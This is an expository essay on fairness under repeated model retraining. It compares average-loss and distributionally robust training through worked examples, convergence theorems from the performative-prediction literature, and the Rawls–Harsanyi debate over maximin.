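The same trade-off appears if the developer switches to robust training late. Suppose average-loss retraining has left 100b users in the larger group and about b in the smaller, a share of 1%. This is below the 1.5% threshold, but robust training still gives a model of only 0.18, compared with 0.98 for average-loss training. Over the next four rounds, the smaller group's share recovers mostly because users leave the larger group, which falls from 100b to about 4b, while the smaller grows to about 1.6b.

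Robust retraining also copes with cases that average-loss retraining does not. With absolute loss, the average-loss model jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the shares differ, while the robust model stays at 0 down to the same threshold of 1.5%. If 60 newcomers join one group for every 40 who join the other, robust retraining gives both groups the same retention, and the population settles at 60/40 instead of moving further and further from it. If newcomers split exactly as the current users do, robust retraining keeps the model from widening the gap but no longer narrows it, and chance variation can build up over many rounds.

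The example is especially easy for robust training because everyone in a group has the same loss. The worst-case distribution can't put extra weight on just a few high-loss people in the larger group, so it puts that weight on the small group, even without group labels.

### The simulations and the autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, one of which extends the median example to three groups whose values cluster around the corners of a triangle. The loss is the distance from the model to a user's value, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. Under average-loss retraining, the point that serves all three groups equally was unstable, and the only stable fixed points were the corners, where one group dominates. Under robust retraining, equal shares were the only stable fixed point. This result is stronger than what Proposition 4 guarantees, but it comes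 from a simulation of one symmetric case.

The second task was classification, with two groups that each formed a cluster of points and had their own best dividing line between the two labels. One line could classify both groups fairly well, but the best line for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. A thousand people joined each group every round, and users left at a rate equal to the classifier's error rate. The researchers retrained a logistic regression for hundreds of rounds and repeated the experiment ten times. The minority's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds on most runs with average-loss training, but held near 80% with robust training. In a separate test with a minority of just 1%, the robust classifier was still about 75% accurate for that minority. The researchers had set η to suit a minimum share of 0.2, so robust training protected a group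 much smaller than they had assumed.

In the third task, real people used systems that suggest the next word as someone types. The researchers trained these systems using 366,361 tweets that an earlier project had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training data. For each share, they trained one system on average loss and one on robust loss, for a total of ten. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one system. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would use such a system for their own writing. Fifty workers tried each combination of dialect and system, giving 1,000 responses.

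The researchers estimated from these answers how satisfaction and retention vary with the mix of training data, and used the estimates in their model of who stays and who leaves. With robust training instead of average-loss training, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention rose from 0.70 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for Standard American English. The difference in retention compounds over repeated rounds, so a group with retention of 0.70 settles at 3.3 times its number of newcomers per round, and a group with retention of 0.85 settles at 6.7 times.

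This is evidence that robust training can improve a product for a minority, as judged by people using it. It is weaker evidence about repeated retraining, because the study asked workers only once whether they would keep using the product, and it simulated the retraining loop. The workers also typed assigned tweets, so those in the African-American English condition did not necessarily speak that dialect.

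In the written comments, workers seemed to value a completed slang word more than a completed common word, although the training loss does not distinguish between the two. Part of the gain may therefore come from what robust training happened to learn about slang, and that part might not appear in a different product.

### When one group is harder to predict

In the ±1 example, minimising the highest loss also makes the losses equal, because the two groups are equally hard to serve. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) notes that, in general, group DRO minimises only the worst-case loss, while many fairness constraints hold the groups to the same level.

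For example, suppose all 900 people in group A have the value 0, while half of the 100 people in group B have the value −1 and half have the value 3. If the model predicts the same value θ for everyone, the average squared losses are R(A) = θ² and R(B) = (θ − 1)² + 4. Group B's loss is never below 4 because no single prediction suits both halves of the group.

| Objective | θ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Total loss |
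|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.81 | 490 |
| Lowest highest loss (group DRO) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1,300 |
| Lowest average loss with no group above 4.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 650 |
| Equal losses | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6,250 |

Group DRO makes group B's loss as low as possible, but it is still four times A's. B would therefore keep losing members faster than A. The groups' shares can settle because the model no longer depends on them, but robust training cannot make members of the two groups equally likely to stay.

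The model in the last row is the only one with equal losses, and it is worse for both groups than the group DRO model. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), and they object that many methods for enforcing fairness do this. In cancer screening, a developer could close a gap in detection rates by missing more cancers in the better-served group, without helping anyone. They propose requiring a minimum rate for every group rather than equal rates.

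Group DRO mostly escapes this objection. Diana and colleagues show that its highest group loss never exceeds the loss that all groups share under an equal-loss model, so every group does at least as well. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) makes a similar comparison with minimum rates. Both approaches harm other groups only when necessary to help the worst-off. However, minimax methods treat inaccuracy as the harm, while minimum rates can also cover harms such as being passed over for selection.

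The objection does apply to anyone who judges end states by the loss gap alone. The philosopher Larry Temkin defends the value of equality against it by arguing that a levelled-down state can be better in one respect, because it is more equal, and still be worse overall. On that view the loss gap is a legitimate measure but should not be the only one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a way to build this into a fairness rule, by combining equality with a baseline for each group and not letting the rule push any group below its baseline. Changing which quantity the rule equalizes is not enough. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule can require groups to match on the welfare of their worst-off members and still level that welfare down.

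With three or more groups, minimax fairness can leave a tie between two models that have the same highest group loss, even if one serves the other groups much worse. *Minimax Group Fairness* breaks such ties by choosing the lowest overall loss, which makes the choice depend on group shares again. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) instead minimises the second-highest group loss among the tied models, then the third-highest, and so on. This rule ignores group shares, but it can be sensitive to small errors. Suppose one model has group errors of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.52, 0 and 0.50. The rule picks the first. If an estimation error lets the highest loss rise to 0.51, the rule can mix the two models equally, which raises the third group's error from 0 to 0.25. The paper therefore uses a more stable definition for approximate solutions. Repeated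 retraining uses a new sample each round, so the simpler definition could make some groups' losses jump from round to round.

A more serious problem arises inside the groups. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) observes that worst-group objectives are Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them. Group B's loss is an average over its current members, so training still minimizes average loss inside group B. Its two halves, at −1 and 3, are in the same position as the two groups in the ±1 example. If a fraction e^(−0.1·loss) of users stay and equal numbers join each half, the same stability calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.21, so a small gap between the halves grows by about a fifth each round, even under group DRO. The argument that group DRO removes the shares from the objective holds only for the groups that the developer has named, and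 only if the mix of people inside them stays fixed. An uncertainty ball can protect unnamed groups, which is a reason to prefer it if its bound is tight enough to be useful.

### Rawls, Harsanyi and the price of protecting the worst-off

In the example with the hard-to-predict group, group DRO raises the loss of 900 people by 0.99 each to lower the loss of 100 people by 0.81 each. Whether this is fairer depends on how much priority the worst-off group should have. Hashimoto and colleagues follow Rawls here. They treat predictive accuracy as a resource to be allocated, and cite his view that putting the worst-off group first is stable over time as well as fair.

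Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it, a situation he calls the original position. He argues that they would follow the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists the three conditions under which he thinks this is rational: there is little basis for estimating probabilities, the guaranteed minimum is acceptable and people care little about gaining more, and the other options have outcomes that people could not accept. Rawls later gave the condition about probabilities only a minor role.

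Rawls also argues from stability. People must be able to keep to the principles they choose, and those who lose out so that others can gain more will tend to resent the arrangement. People become attached to institutions that look after their interests. Hashimoto and colleagues see a parallel in the users of a product, who stay if it serves them well. The parallel is loose, because Rawls wants citizens to support their institutions from a sense of justice and not just because they benefit. For a retention function to apply, people need only respond to their own losses.

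In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist Harsanyi argues that maximin is irrational. He gives the example of choosing between a poor job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules out that job however unlikely a crash is. He argues that maximin also gives the wrong moral answers. In his second example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Giving absolute priority to the worst-off means treating the patient with cancer, although the drug would do far more good for the other.

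Harsanyi instead assumes an equal chance of being anyone and chooses the option with the highest expected welfare. For a model, that means the lowest average loss over the whole population. In the example, this is 0.49 per person, compared with 1.30 for group DRO.

Rawls held that maximin is generally a poor guide to choices under uncertainty, but he defended it for the original position because that choice is made once, cannot be undone and affects all of a person's prospects. Refusing to gamble under those conditions is more like buying insurance than like avoiding every flight. He also replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it isn't meant for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answers that the number of people involved makes no moral difference, since a government allocating medical care to hundreds of thousands of people faces the same choice as the doctor.

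If Rawls's reply succeeds, it makes his principle harder to apply to machine learning. A speech recogniser is not the basic structure of a society, and its users can stop using it. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) raises this problem for fairness research in general, and treats it as an open question whether principles for a whole society can justify a measure for a single system. The Rawlsian case is stronger for a system that people cannot easily avoid and whose worst outcomes they could not accept.

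Another response is to give the worst-off less than absolute priority. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) develops less risk-averse versions of the original position, and justifies maximin as a response to uncertainty. Shrinking the uncertainty ball has a similar effect, since a radius of zero gives the average loss. For known groups, *Minimax Group Fairness* minimises the average loss while keeping every group's loss below a limit. In the example, raising B's limit from 4 to 4.25 reduces A's loss from 1 to 0.25. This version also protects against shrinking shares over most of the range. While B has less than half of the users, the limit alone determines the model, so θ stays at 0.5 as the shares change.

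Harsanyi's objection also supports average-loss retraining less than it may appear to, because his principle counts everyone and average-loss retraining counts only the people who remain. In the ±1 example, the robust end state has an average loss of 1 over the original population and the average-loss end state has 2, so a utilitarian should prefer the robust one. Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation in many practical applications, though not as a basic moral principle. A developer could therefore reject Rawls and still choose a robust objective, as a way to keep the training data from omitting people who have left. But where a group is hard to serve whatever the developer does, as in the example with groups A and B, robust training can do far more harm than good by the utilitarian measure.

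Hashimoto and colleagues also call their method unsuitable for high-stakes classifiers in lending, criminal justice and admissions. Fairness in these areas often concerns groups with a history of discrimination, and the high-loss examples that the method emphasises may not belong to those groups. The method also cannot enforce fairness towards a named group. The researchers regard fairness as a causal question, so a method that only reweights observed data can address just part of it.

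## The case that repeated robust retraining converges to fair models in general

Hashimoto and colleagues deal with one way a model changes its own data, by causing people to leave. But loan applicants may also close a credit line because the scoring model counts it, and listeners' tastes may drift towards whatever a recommender plays them. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, try to extend the case for robust retraining to changes of any kind. They start from a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues on when average-loss retraining settles on a single model, and prove a counterpart for robust retraining. They conclude that robust retraining should settle on fair models, while average-loss retraining may settle on unfair ones.

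### When average-loss retraining settles

Deploying a new model changes the data, so the best fit moves. If it always moves by less than the model just did, the corrections shrink and the process settles. The theorem turns this into a condition on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If raising a parameter by 1 makes every applicant's reported income rise by 0.3, ε is 0.3.
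- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the slope of the loss rises as the model moves by one unit.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much that slope can change when a data point or the model moves by one unit.

If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the average loss changes by at most εβ. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the new minimum lies at most εβ/γ from the old one. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so there is only one fixed point, and each round multiplies the model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges to the fixed point from any starting model. With a factor of ½, less than a thousandth of the initial distance remains after ten rounds.

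Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. The earlier sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 comes from a loss with no curvature.

For the squared loss (θ − value)², γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. If everyone's value is 1 + b × θ, then ε is the absolute value of b. Retraining follows the map from the first section, next x = 1 + b × current x, which converges when b is between −1 and 1.

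### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but not necessarily the best overall. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces.

One example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. When a feature X is 1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ, while the true probability is ½ + μ + εθ. When X is −1, the forecast is ½ − θ and the true probability is ½ − μ − εθ. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125. At that limit, the forecast when X is 1 is 62.5%, which equals the true probability of heads.

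The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. It forecasts a 66.7% chance of heads, but the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. Its squared loss is slightly lower, at 0.2333 compared with 0.2344, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering the loss steering, as opposed to learning.

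Steering matters for fairness because a developer can lower the loss by changing who the model has to serve. In the ±1 example, the average loss over current users is lowest when one group has left, so an optimal model need not be fairer than a stable one. An optimal model is also harder to identify. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable from the data it produces, but checking whether it is optimal requires the data that every alternative would produce.

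### The robust theorem

Peet-Pare and colleagues prove their counterpart for robust training with an uncertainty ball. When the deployed model changes, the data move, and so does the worst-case distribution inside the ball. They introduce a number ω to limit how much further the worst case moves than the data do. If the data move by 0.1 and the worst case by at most 0.2, ω is 2. They also require the robust loss itself to be strongly convex and smooth, with constants γ and β. Robust retraining then reaches a single stable model if

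ωε < γ/β.

An experiment in their appendix shows what ω does. The model is a single number θ, fit to a minority with 20% of the data and a majority with 80%, each clustered tightly around its own mean. After each round, the majority's mean moves to θ/2, and the minority's mean either stays at 4 or moves to 2θ. The average-loss model is the overall mean. The robust model is close to the midpoint between the group means, because the ball is wide enough for the worst case to put all its weight on either group.

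| Minority's mean | Next average-loss model | Where it settles | Next robust model | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 | 0.8 + 0.4θ | 1.33 | 2 + 0.25θ | 2.67 |
| Moves to 2θ | 0.8θ | 0 | 1.25θ | Grows without limit |

These formulas closely match what the researchers observed. In the first row, the average-loss model ends with a squared loss of 0.44 for the majority and 7.11 for the minority, while the robust model ends with 1.78 for both, as supporters of robust retraining hope. The robust model also settles faster.

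In the second row, where the minority reacts four times as strongly as the majority, average-loss retraining settles and robust retraining does not. Average-loss training gives the minority a fifth of the weight, so a unit change in θ moves the next model by 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Robust training effectively gives it half the weight, which raises the figure to 1.25. If the majority is the strongly reacting group instead, the average-loss figure is 1.7 and the robust one is still 1.25. Both then diverge, and average-loss retraining diverges faster, as Peet-Pare and colleagues also found. Which objective is more stable therefore depends on whether the people who gain weight under robust training react to the model more strongly than everyone else. Jin and colleagues argue separately that standard robust retraining can fail to settle.

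### Are the robust conditions realistic?

A smooth, strongly convex loss is enough to meet two of the three conditions for average-loss retraining, but not for robust retraining, because the worst-case distribution can change abruptly. Peet-Pare and colleagues call their proof "somewhat unsatisfying" because it leaves open when the robust conditions hold. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the assumptions "unrealistic".

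In the first row of the table, the worst case puts all its weight on the minority when θ is below 2.67, because the minority then has the higher loss, and all its weight on the majority when θ is above 2.67. At 2.67, a tiny change in the model switches the worst case from one group to the other. If everyone in a group has the same value, no finite ω is large enough for that jump, and the robust loss has a kink there, so its slope is undefined. A little variation within the groups makes ω finite but very large. The conditions are therefore hardest to meet where the two groups have equal losses, which is the outcome the fairness argument relies on. Robust retraining still converges in this example, but the theorem does not explain why.

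The proof also has a gap. It holds the worst-case distribution for the deployed model fixed while choosing the next model, but robust training finds a new worst case for every candidate model. In the first-row example, holding the worst case fixed makes the sequence alternate between 4 and 2 forever, while actual robust retraining settles at 2.67.

The theorem is therefore weaker support for convergence than its resemblance to the original suggests. The experiments carry more of the argument.

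### Tests on credit data and on two groups

The first experiment repeats a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, using records of 18,358 real borrowers. The classifier predicts financial distress, and simulated borrowers respond by changing three of their ten features to lower their predicted risk. Each of these features changes by ε times the weight the classifier gives it. Both methods converged at ε = 0.01, and robust retraining also converged at ε = 1. At ε = 10 both stayed within a small range of models, and at ε = 100 neither settled. The data include no demographic information, so this experiment could not test fairness.

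The researchers generated data with 80% of people in group A and 20% in group B. Each person has ten features and counts as qualified if their features add up to more than their own group's average. Group B's features are lower on average, but half of each group is qualified. The researchers meant group B to represent applicants whose CVs look less impressive because they had fewer opportunities. A linear classifier can separate the qualified from the unqualified within either group, but no single one can do so for both. People can change five of the ten features in response to the classifier. The table gives the accuracy after 30 rounds.

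| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, group A | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.898 |
| Average loss, group B | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Average loss, everyone | 0.834 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Robust, group A | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.738 |
| Robust, group B | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| Robust, everyone | 0.684 | 0.701 | 0.725 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the average-loss classifier is nearly useless for group B. At ε = 0.01, robust training raises B's accuracy by 13 points and lowers A's by about 21. It is fairer by the accuracy gap and by the accuracy of the worst-served group, but it makes nearly twice as many mistakes in total. Its advantage also shrinks as people respond more strongly, with the accuracy gap under robust training growing from 1.7 points at ε = 0.01 to 7.8 at ε = 0.5.

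This is good evidence that robust training can maintain accuracy for a minority while people adapt to the model, but weaker evidence about fixed points. By a strict standard, average-loss retraining did not converge at any value of ε, and robust retraining converged only at ε = 0.01. At the other values in the table, the models kept changing within a small range, and the researchers could not explain why.

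Nobody leaves in this simulation, so each group's share of the population never changes. Group B's accuracy under average-loss retraining is the same at all three values of ε, which suggests that the feedback adds little to the unfairness. The average-loss classifier does poorly on group B because the group is small and different, and it would do so even on data that never changed. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether robust retraining prevents disparity amplification.

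### From a stable model to a fair one

The theorem concerns whether a single stable model exists and whether retraining reaches it, not whether that model is fair. Peet-Pare and colleagues infer fairness by reasoning that robust training should perform similarly across groups on fixed data, so a fixed point of robust retraining should be fair too.

Convergence supports one step of this inference. At a fixed point, deploying the model reproduces the data it was trained on, so any equality between groups in the training data carries over to deployment. Before that point, equality may not carry over. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a predictor can meet a standard such as equal error rates on its training data and violate it once people or institutions respond to its predictions. The inference also requires that robust training produce equality on fixed data, which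 convergence does not establish.

Even if it does, everyone can end up worse off. Suppose a recommender describes music by a single number and plays everyone tracks at θ. 80% of listeners like music at 0, and their taste never changes. The other 20% have a taste of 1 + 1.5θ, which becomes more extreme as the recommender caters to it. With squared loss, and a ball wide enough to give either group half the weight, robust and average-loss retraining each converge to a single model from any start.

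| | Average-loss retraining | Robust retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Next model | 0.2 + 0.3θ | 0.5 + 0.75θ |
| Final model | 0.29 | 2 |
| Minority's final taste | 1.43 | 4 |
| Majority's final loss | 0.08 | 4 |
| Minority's final loss | 1.31 | 4 |

The robust model gives both groups equal loss, but that loss is three times as high for the minority and about fifty times as high for the majority as under the average-loss model. This could not happen on a single dataset, because the robust model here minimises the highest group loss. But the two stable models are fitted to different data. As robust retraining moves the model towards the minority, the minority moves further away and the model follows. Whether real groups react like this is an empirical question. The example shows only that a unique, stable robust model with equal group losses can be worse for the group it was meant to protect.

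### Where both theorems apply, neither method runs away

Another problem for the comparison is that average-loss retraining, when the conditions of its theorem hold, also has a single stable model and reaches it from any start. That model may be unfair, but a small chance imbalance between groups cannot grow so large that one group disappears.

The ±1 example has three end states, so its runaway must break the theorem's conditions. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the data depend only on the current model, while in the ±1 example the number of users also depends on how many there were before. To compare the two, suppose the developer waits for the population to settle before each retraining. With retention e^(−loss), a small change in θ near the fair point then moves the next model by about 1.16 times as much, which is over the limit of 1.

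For the less forgiving users, whose retention is e^(−2·loss), the figure is only 0.63 near the fair point. But the theorem requires a limit that holds between every pair of models, and here the limit fails for models close to the larger group's value. This fits the earlier finding that a small gap closes and a large one keeps growing.

So these two theorems cannot show that robust retraining prevents a runaway that average-loss retraining would cause. Where both apply, both methods settle, and the question is which of the two settled models is fairer. The strongest case for robust retraining would be one where its condition holds and the average-loss condition fails. The ±1 example behaves like such a case, but the robust theorem does not cover it, because the worst case again jumps from one group to the other at the fair point. The evidence that robust retraining prevents a runaway there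 comes from direct calculation.

### Other kinds of robustness

Some later work has firmer convergence results but often uses robustness to protect against something other than neglect of a small group. Jia and colleagues, for example, aim to protect against a sample that does not represent the population. Their method can use a Wasserstein ball, which contains the distributions reachable by moving data points a short distance, whereas the earlier kind of uncertainty ball only allows reweighting of existing points.

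For a certain class of losses, Jia and colleagues show that this robust loss equals the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters. The penalty adds curvature, ρ, so the condition for convergence becomes ε < (γ + ρ)/β. Robust retraining can therefore converge where average-loss retraining would not. In a simulation with 200 training examples from the credit data, it converged faster than average-loss retraining, and it did better on new data when borrowers responded strongly. The researchers did not compare results across groups.

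This penalty pulls the model towards zero regardless of who is badly served. In the first toy model, a penalty of θ² moves the average-loss model from 0.1 to 0.05, further from the small group's value of 1.

Wang and colleagues' convergence proof is one of the two reasons given earlier for expecting robust retraining to end up fairer. Their method also uses a Wasserstein ball to protect against limited or noisy samples. An imaginary adversary moves each data point to raise the loss, with a penalty of λ times the squared distance moved. A lower λ means more robustness. In the toy model, if λ is constant and above 1 and points can move anywhere, the adversary multiplies every squared loss by λ/(λ − 1). This does not change which model is best, so the robust model is still 0.1 and the small group does not benefit.

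More robustness also makes convergence harder here, unlike in Jia and colleagues' result. The procedure chooses the adversary's moves against the previous model, and in the toy model it converges only if λ is above 2, even when the data don't change in response to the model. On the credit data, it converged within 20 rounds for every ε up to 100. After borrowers had responded, it was more accurate than average-loss training, but Wang and colleagues reported accuracy only for borrowers as a whole.

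The two reasons for expecting a fairer end state therefore depend on different methods. Reweighting can protect a small group, but the conditions of its convergence theorem are hard to meet. The Wasserstein methods, which have better-supported convergence theorems, do not necessarily protect the group.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with missing outcomes. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the method is designed for the worst case. In one test, which used a lending simulation built for studying long-term fairness, the lender's decisions changed people's credit scores. The increase in loss when a new model was applied to the data it produced fell below 0.0001. This measures how settled the process is, but a settled process can still serve one group badly.

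Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, do measure group losses. Their method protects against a wrong assumption about how people will react by considering every alternative within a chosen distance of the developer's model of those reactions. In one of their examples, a minority reacts differently from the population as a whole. They look for the robust version of the optimal model, so their results do not show where repeated retraining would end.

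In practice, they minimise the average of e^(α × loss), where a higher α gives more weight to high losses. At α = 1, an example with a loss of 2 has about seven times the influence of one with a loss of 0. In a simulation similar to the two-group experiment of Peet-Pare and colleagues, raising α narrowed the gap between the majority and the minority but increased the overall average loss. Xue and Sun chose α so that the minority's loss would be at most about 25% above the majority's. They needed group labels for a small sample to make this choice, but not for training.

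## The case that standard robust retraining may never settle

The convergence theorem for robust retraining has conditions that are hard to meet, and it does not cover what happens when they fail. Jin and colleagues argue, in the version of their paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, that retraining may then never settle. They show that average-loss retraining can reach unfair fixed points, argue that common fairness methods can prevent retraining from reaching a fixed point, and propose three replacements. Their example against robust training fails when solved exactly, because the process stops after one round. A narrower warning is still correct, and it also applies to one of their replacements.

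### Fixed points that serve one group

Jin and colleagues let the next round's data depend on both the current data and the deployed model. Their framework therefore covers the ±1 example, which Perdomo and colleagues' framework does not.

In the paper's first example, 70% of users have the value 1 and 30% have the value 0, and the developer fits a single number with squared loss. Each round, the larger group's share rises by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' losses. The number that minimizes average loss equals the larger group's share, so the amount by which that share exceeds 50% grows by 20% a round. The share goes from 70% to 74%, 78.8%, 84.6%, 91.5% and 99.8%, and the smaller group disappears in the sixth round. Group DRO would choose 0.5 every time, which would give both groups the same loss and keep the shares at 70% and 30%.

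In the second example, mentioned in the first section, nobody leaves but people change their features. Everyone has a score between 0 and 1, and those with at least 0.5 are qualified. The model accepts people whose reported score is above a threshold θ. Members of the larger group, again 70% of the population, can raise their reported score by 0.2θ, and members of the smaller group by only 0.01θ. A threshold of 0.5 + 0.2θ therefore classifies the larger group perfectly. Maximising overall accuracy always selects that threshold, for the same reason that absolute loss selects the larger group's value in the ±1 example. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.62 and 0.624, and settles at 0.625. Accuracy is then 1 for the larger group and 0.88 for the smaller group. All the mistakes are refusals of qualified people in the smaller group, who could not inflate their scores enough.

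Group DRO also settles in this example. It puts the threshold halfway between the two groups' ideal thresholds, so the next threshold is 0.5 + 0.105θ. The threshold converges to 0.559, where both groups have an accuracy of 0.947. The overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 5.3%. So changing features do not by themselves stop robust retraining from converging, and here it converges faster than average-loss retraining.

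### The example in which the model swings

The example against robust training uses squared loss and two groups, one at +1 and one at −1. The groups' shares depend only on the last model, θ. The group at +1 has a share of 0.5 × (1 + θ), and the group at −1 has the rest. The shares start at 0.4 and 0.6. The developer uses a chi-square ball with a radius of 1/6.

Jin and colleagues work through it as follows.

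1. The worst-case weights are 0.6 on the group at +1 and 0.4 on the group at −1. The best model for these weights is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
2. Deploying 0.2 changes the shares to 0.6 and 0.4. The group at −1 now has the higher loss, so the worst-case weights become 0.4 and 0.6, and the best model for them is −0.2.
3. Deploying −0.2 returns the shares to 0.4 and 0.6, and the cycle starts again.

They conclude that repeated robust training swings between 0.2 and −0.2 and never converges.

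But robust training finds new worst-case weights for every candidate model. The table gives the worst-case loss of three models when the shares are 0.4 and 0.6.

| Model | Loss at +1 | Loss at −1 | Worst weights in the ball (+1, −1) | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Any | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.23, 0.77 | 1.26 |

The model 0.2 performs well only while the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, which give it an average loss of 0.96. If the weights can shift to the worst case for each model, it has the highest loss of the three.

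No other model beats 0 either. The paper's distance divides each squared change in weight by the new weight, so equal weights lie at a distance of 0.1²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 0.04, well within the limit of 1/6. With equal weights, the average loss of a model θ is

½ × (1 − θ)² + ½ × (1 + θ)² = 1 + θ².

The worst case must be at least this high, so every model other than 0 has a worst-case loss above 1. The model 0 has a loss of exactly 1 under any weights. Exact robust training therefore chooses 0 in the first round, which makes the shares equal. It then chooses 0 again, so the process stops.

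When solved exactly, the example favours robust retraining over average-loss retraining. Average-loss retraining sets the model to the difference between the shares, −0.2, and deploying that model reproduces the same shares, so retraining stays there. The two groups then have losses of 1.44 and 0.64, while robust retraining gives both groups a loss of 1.

The example does not meet the conditions that guarantee convergence for average-loss retraining, although Jin and colleagues also present it as a failure under those conditions. In the notation of the earlier theorems, the conditions require ε × (1 + 2β/γ) to be below 1. With squared loss, this means ε must be below 1/3, but here it is 1. Under average-loss retraining, every model from −1 to 1 is a fixed point in this example, whereas the theorem's conditions would allow only one.

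The extended version prints the example in the same form, and there appears to be no published correction or reply.

### Where the swing comes from

The printed calculation finds the worst weights for the previous model, then fits the next model to them. This can make the models alternate between positive and negative values even when they have no effect on the data. Suppose each group's share stays at 50% whatever the developer deploys. If the last model was slightly above 0, the worst weights are higher for the group at −1, and the refitted model is about −0.38. Later models alternate between about 0.38 and −0.38, whereas exact robust training would give 0 in every round.

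Peet-Pare and colleagues use the same shortcut in their convergence proof, and developers can easily do the same in practice. A developer who measures each group's error rate on the deployed model, then gives the worse-served group more weight in the next training run, is using delayed reweighting. If the adjustment is too strong, the two groups take turns being badly served. The minimax algorithm of Diana and colleagues also adjusts weights after measuring losses, but in many small steps within one training run.

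Even if robust retraining did swing as printed, its worst-group loss would be no higher than that of average-loss retraining. The worst-group loss is 1.44 in every round in both cases, but the same group always has it under average-loss retraining, while the groups alternate in the swing.

The worst-case loss in this example also has a kink at θ = 0, where its slope changes from −0.4 to about 1.09. This kind of kink puts equal-loss models outside the theorem of Peet-Pare and colleagues, but here it helps the process settle. The loss is lowest at θ = 0 for any split between about 30/70 and 70/30, so moderate changes in the shares do not move the model. At a split of 20/80, the robust model is −0.2, which brings the shares back to 40/60, and the next model is 0.

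### When exact robust retraining does not settle

The general claim that robust retraining may never settle is still correct. Peet-Pare and colleagues had already seen it fail to settle in their simulation with a strongly reacting minority, and in their credit test at the highest ε, where average-loss retraining also failed to settle. These seem to be the only published cases, and real people's reactions didn't cause the failure in either.

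But it is easy to construct an example in which the model keeps swinging under exact robust training. Suppose 80% of listeners have a fixed taste of 0. The other 20% tire of whatever the recommender plays, so their taste is 1 − 3θ, clipped to stay between −1 and 1. The ball is wide enough to give either group half the weight, so the robust model is always the midpoint between the two tastes.

| | Average-loss retraining | Exact robust retraining |
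|---|---|---|
| Long-run model | 0.125 | Alternates between 0.5 and −0.25 |
| Majority's loss after deployment | 0.02 | 0.25 and 0.06 |
| Minority's loss after deployment | 0.25 | 1.00 and 1.56 |

Each time the robust model shifts toward the minority, the minority shifts away by a larger amount, and the next model overshoots in the other direction. Average-loss training gives the minority a fifth of the weight instead of half, so its corrections are smaller and die out. The minority does worse in every round under robust training than under average-loss training, even though robust training is meant to protect it. This example supports Jin and colleagues' claim better than their own, but it depends on a small group that reacts strongly against the model. If people only leave and their values stay the same, as in the ±1 example, the model does not swing back and forth.

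### Three replacements

Jin and colleagues also consider a penalty on the variance of the group losses, a common way to bring those losses closer together. They worry that it can make the objective non-convex. In their example, two groups are equally large, one with a feature of 1 and a target of −1, the other with a feature of 2 and a target of 1. The model multiplies the feature by θ. With a penalty strength of 0.6, the objective's curvature at θ = 1 is −0.4, so the usual convergence theorem no longer applies.

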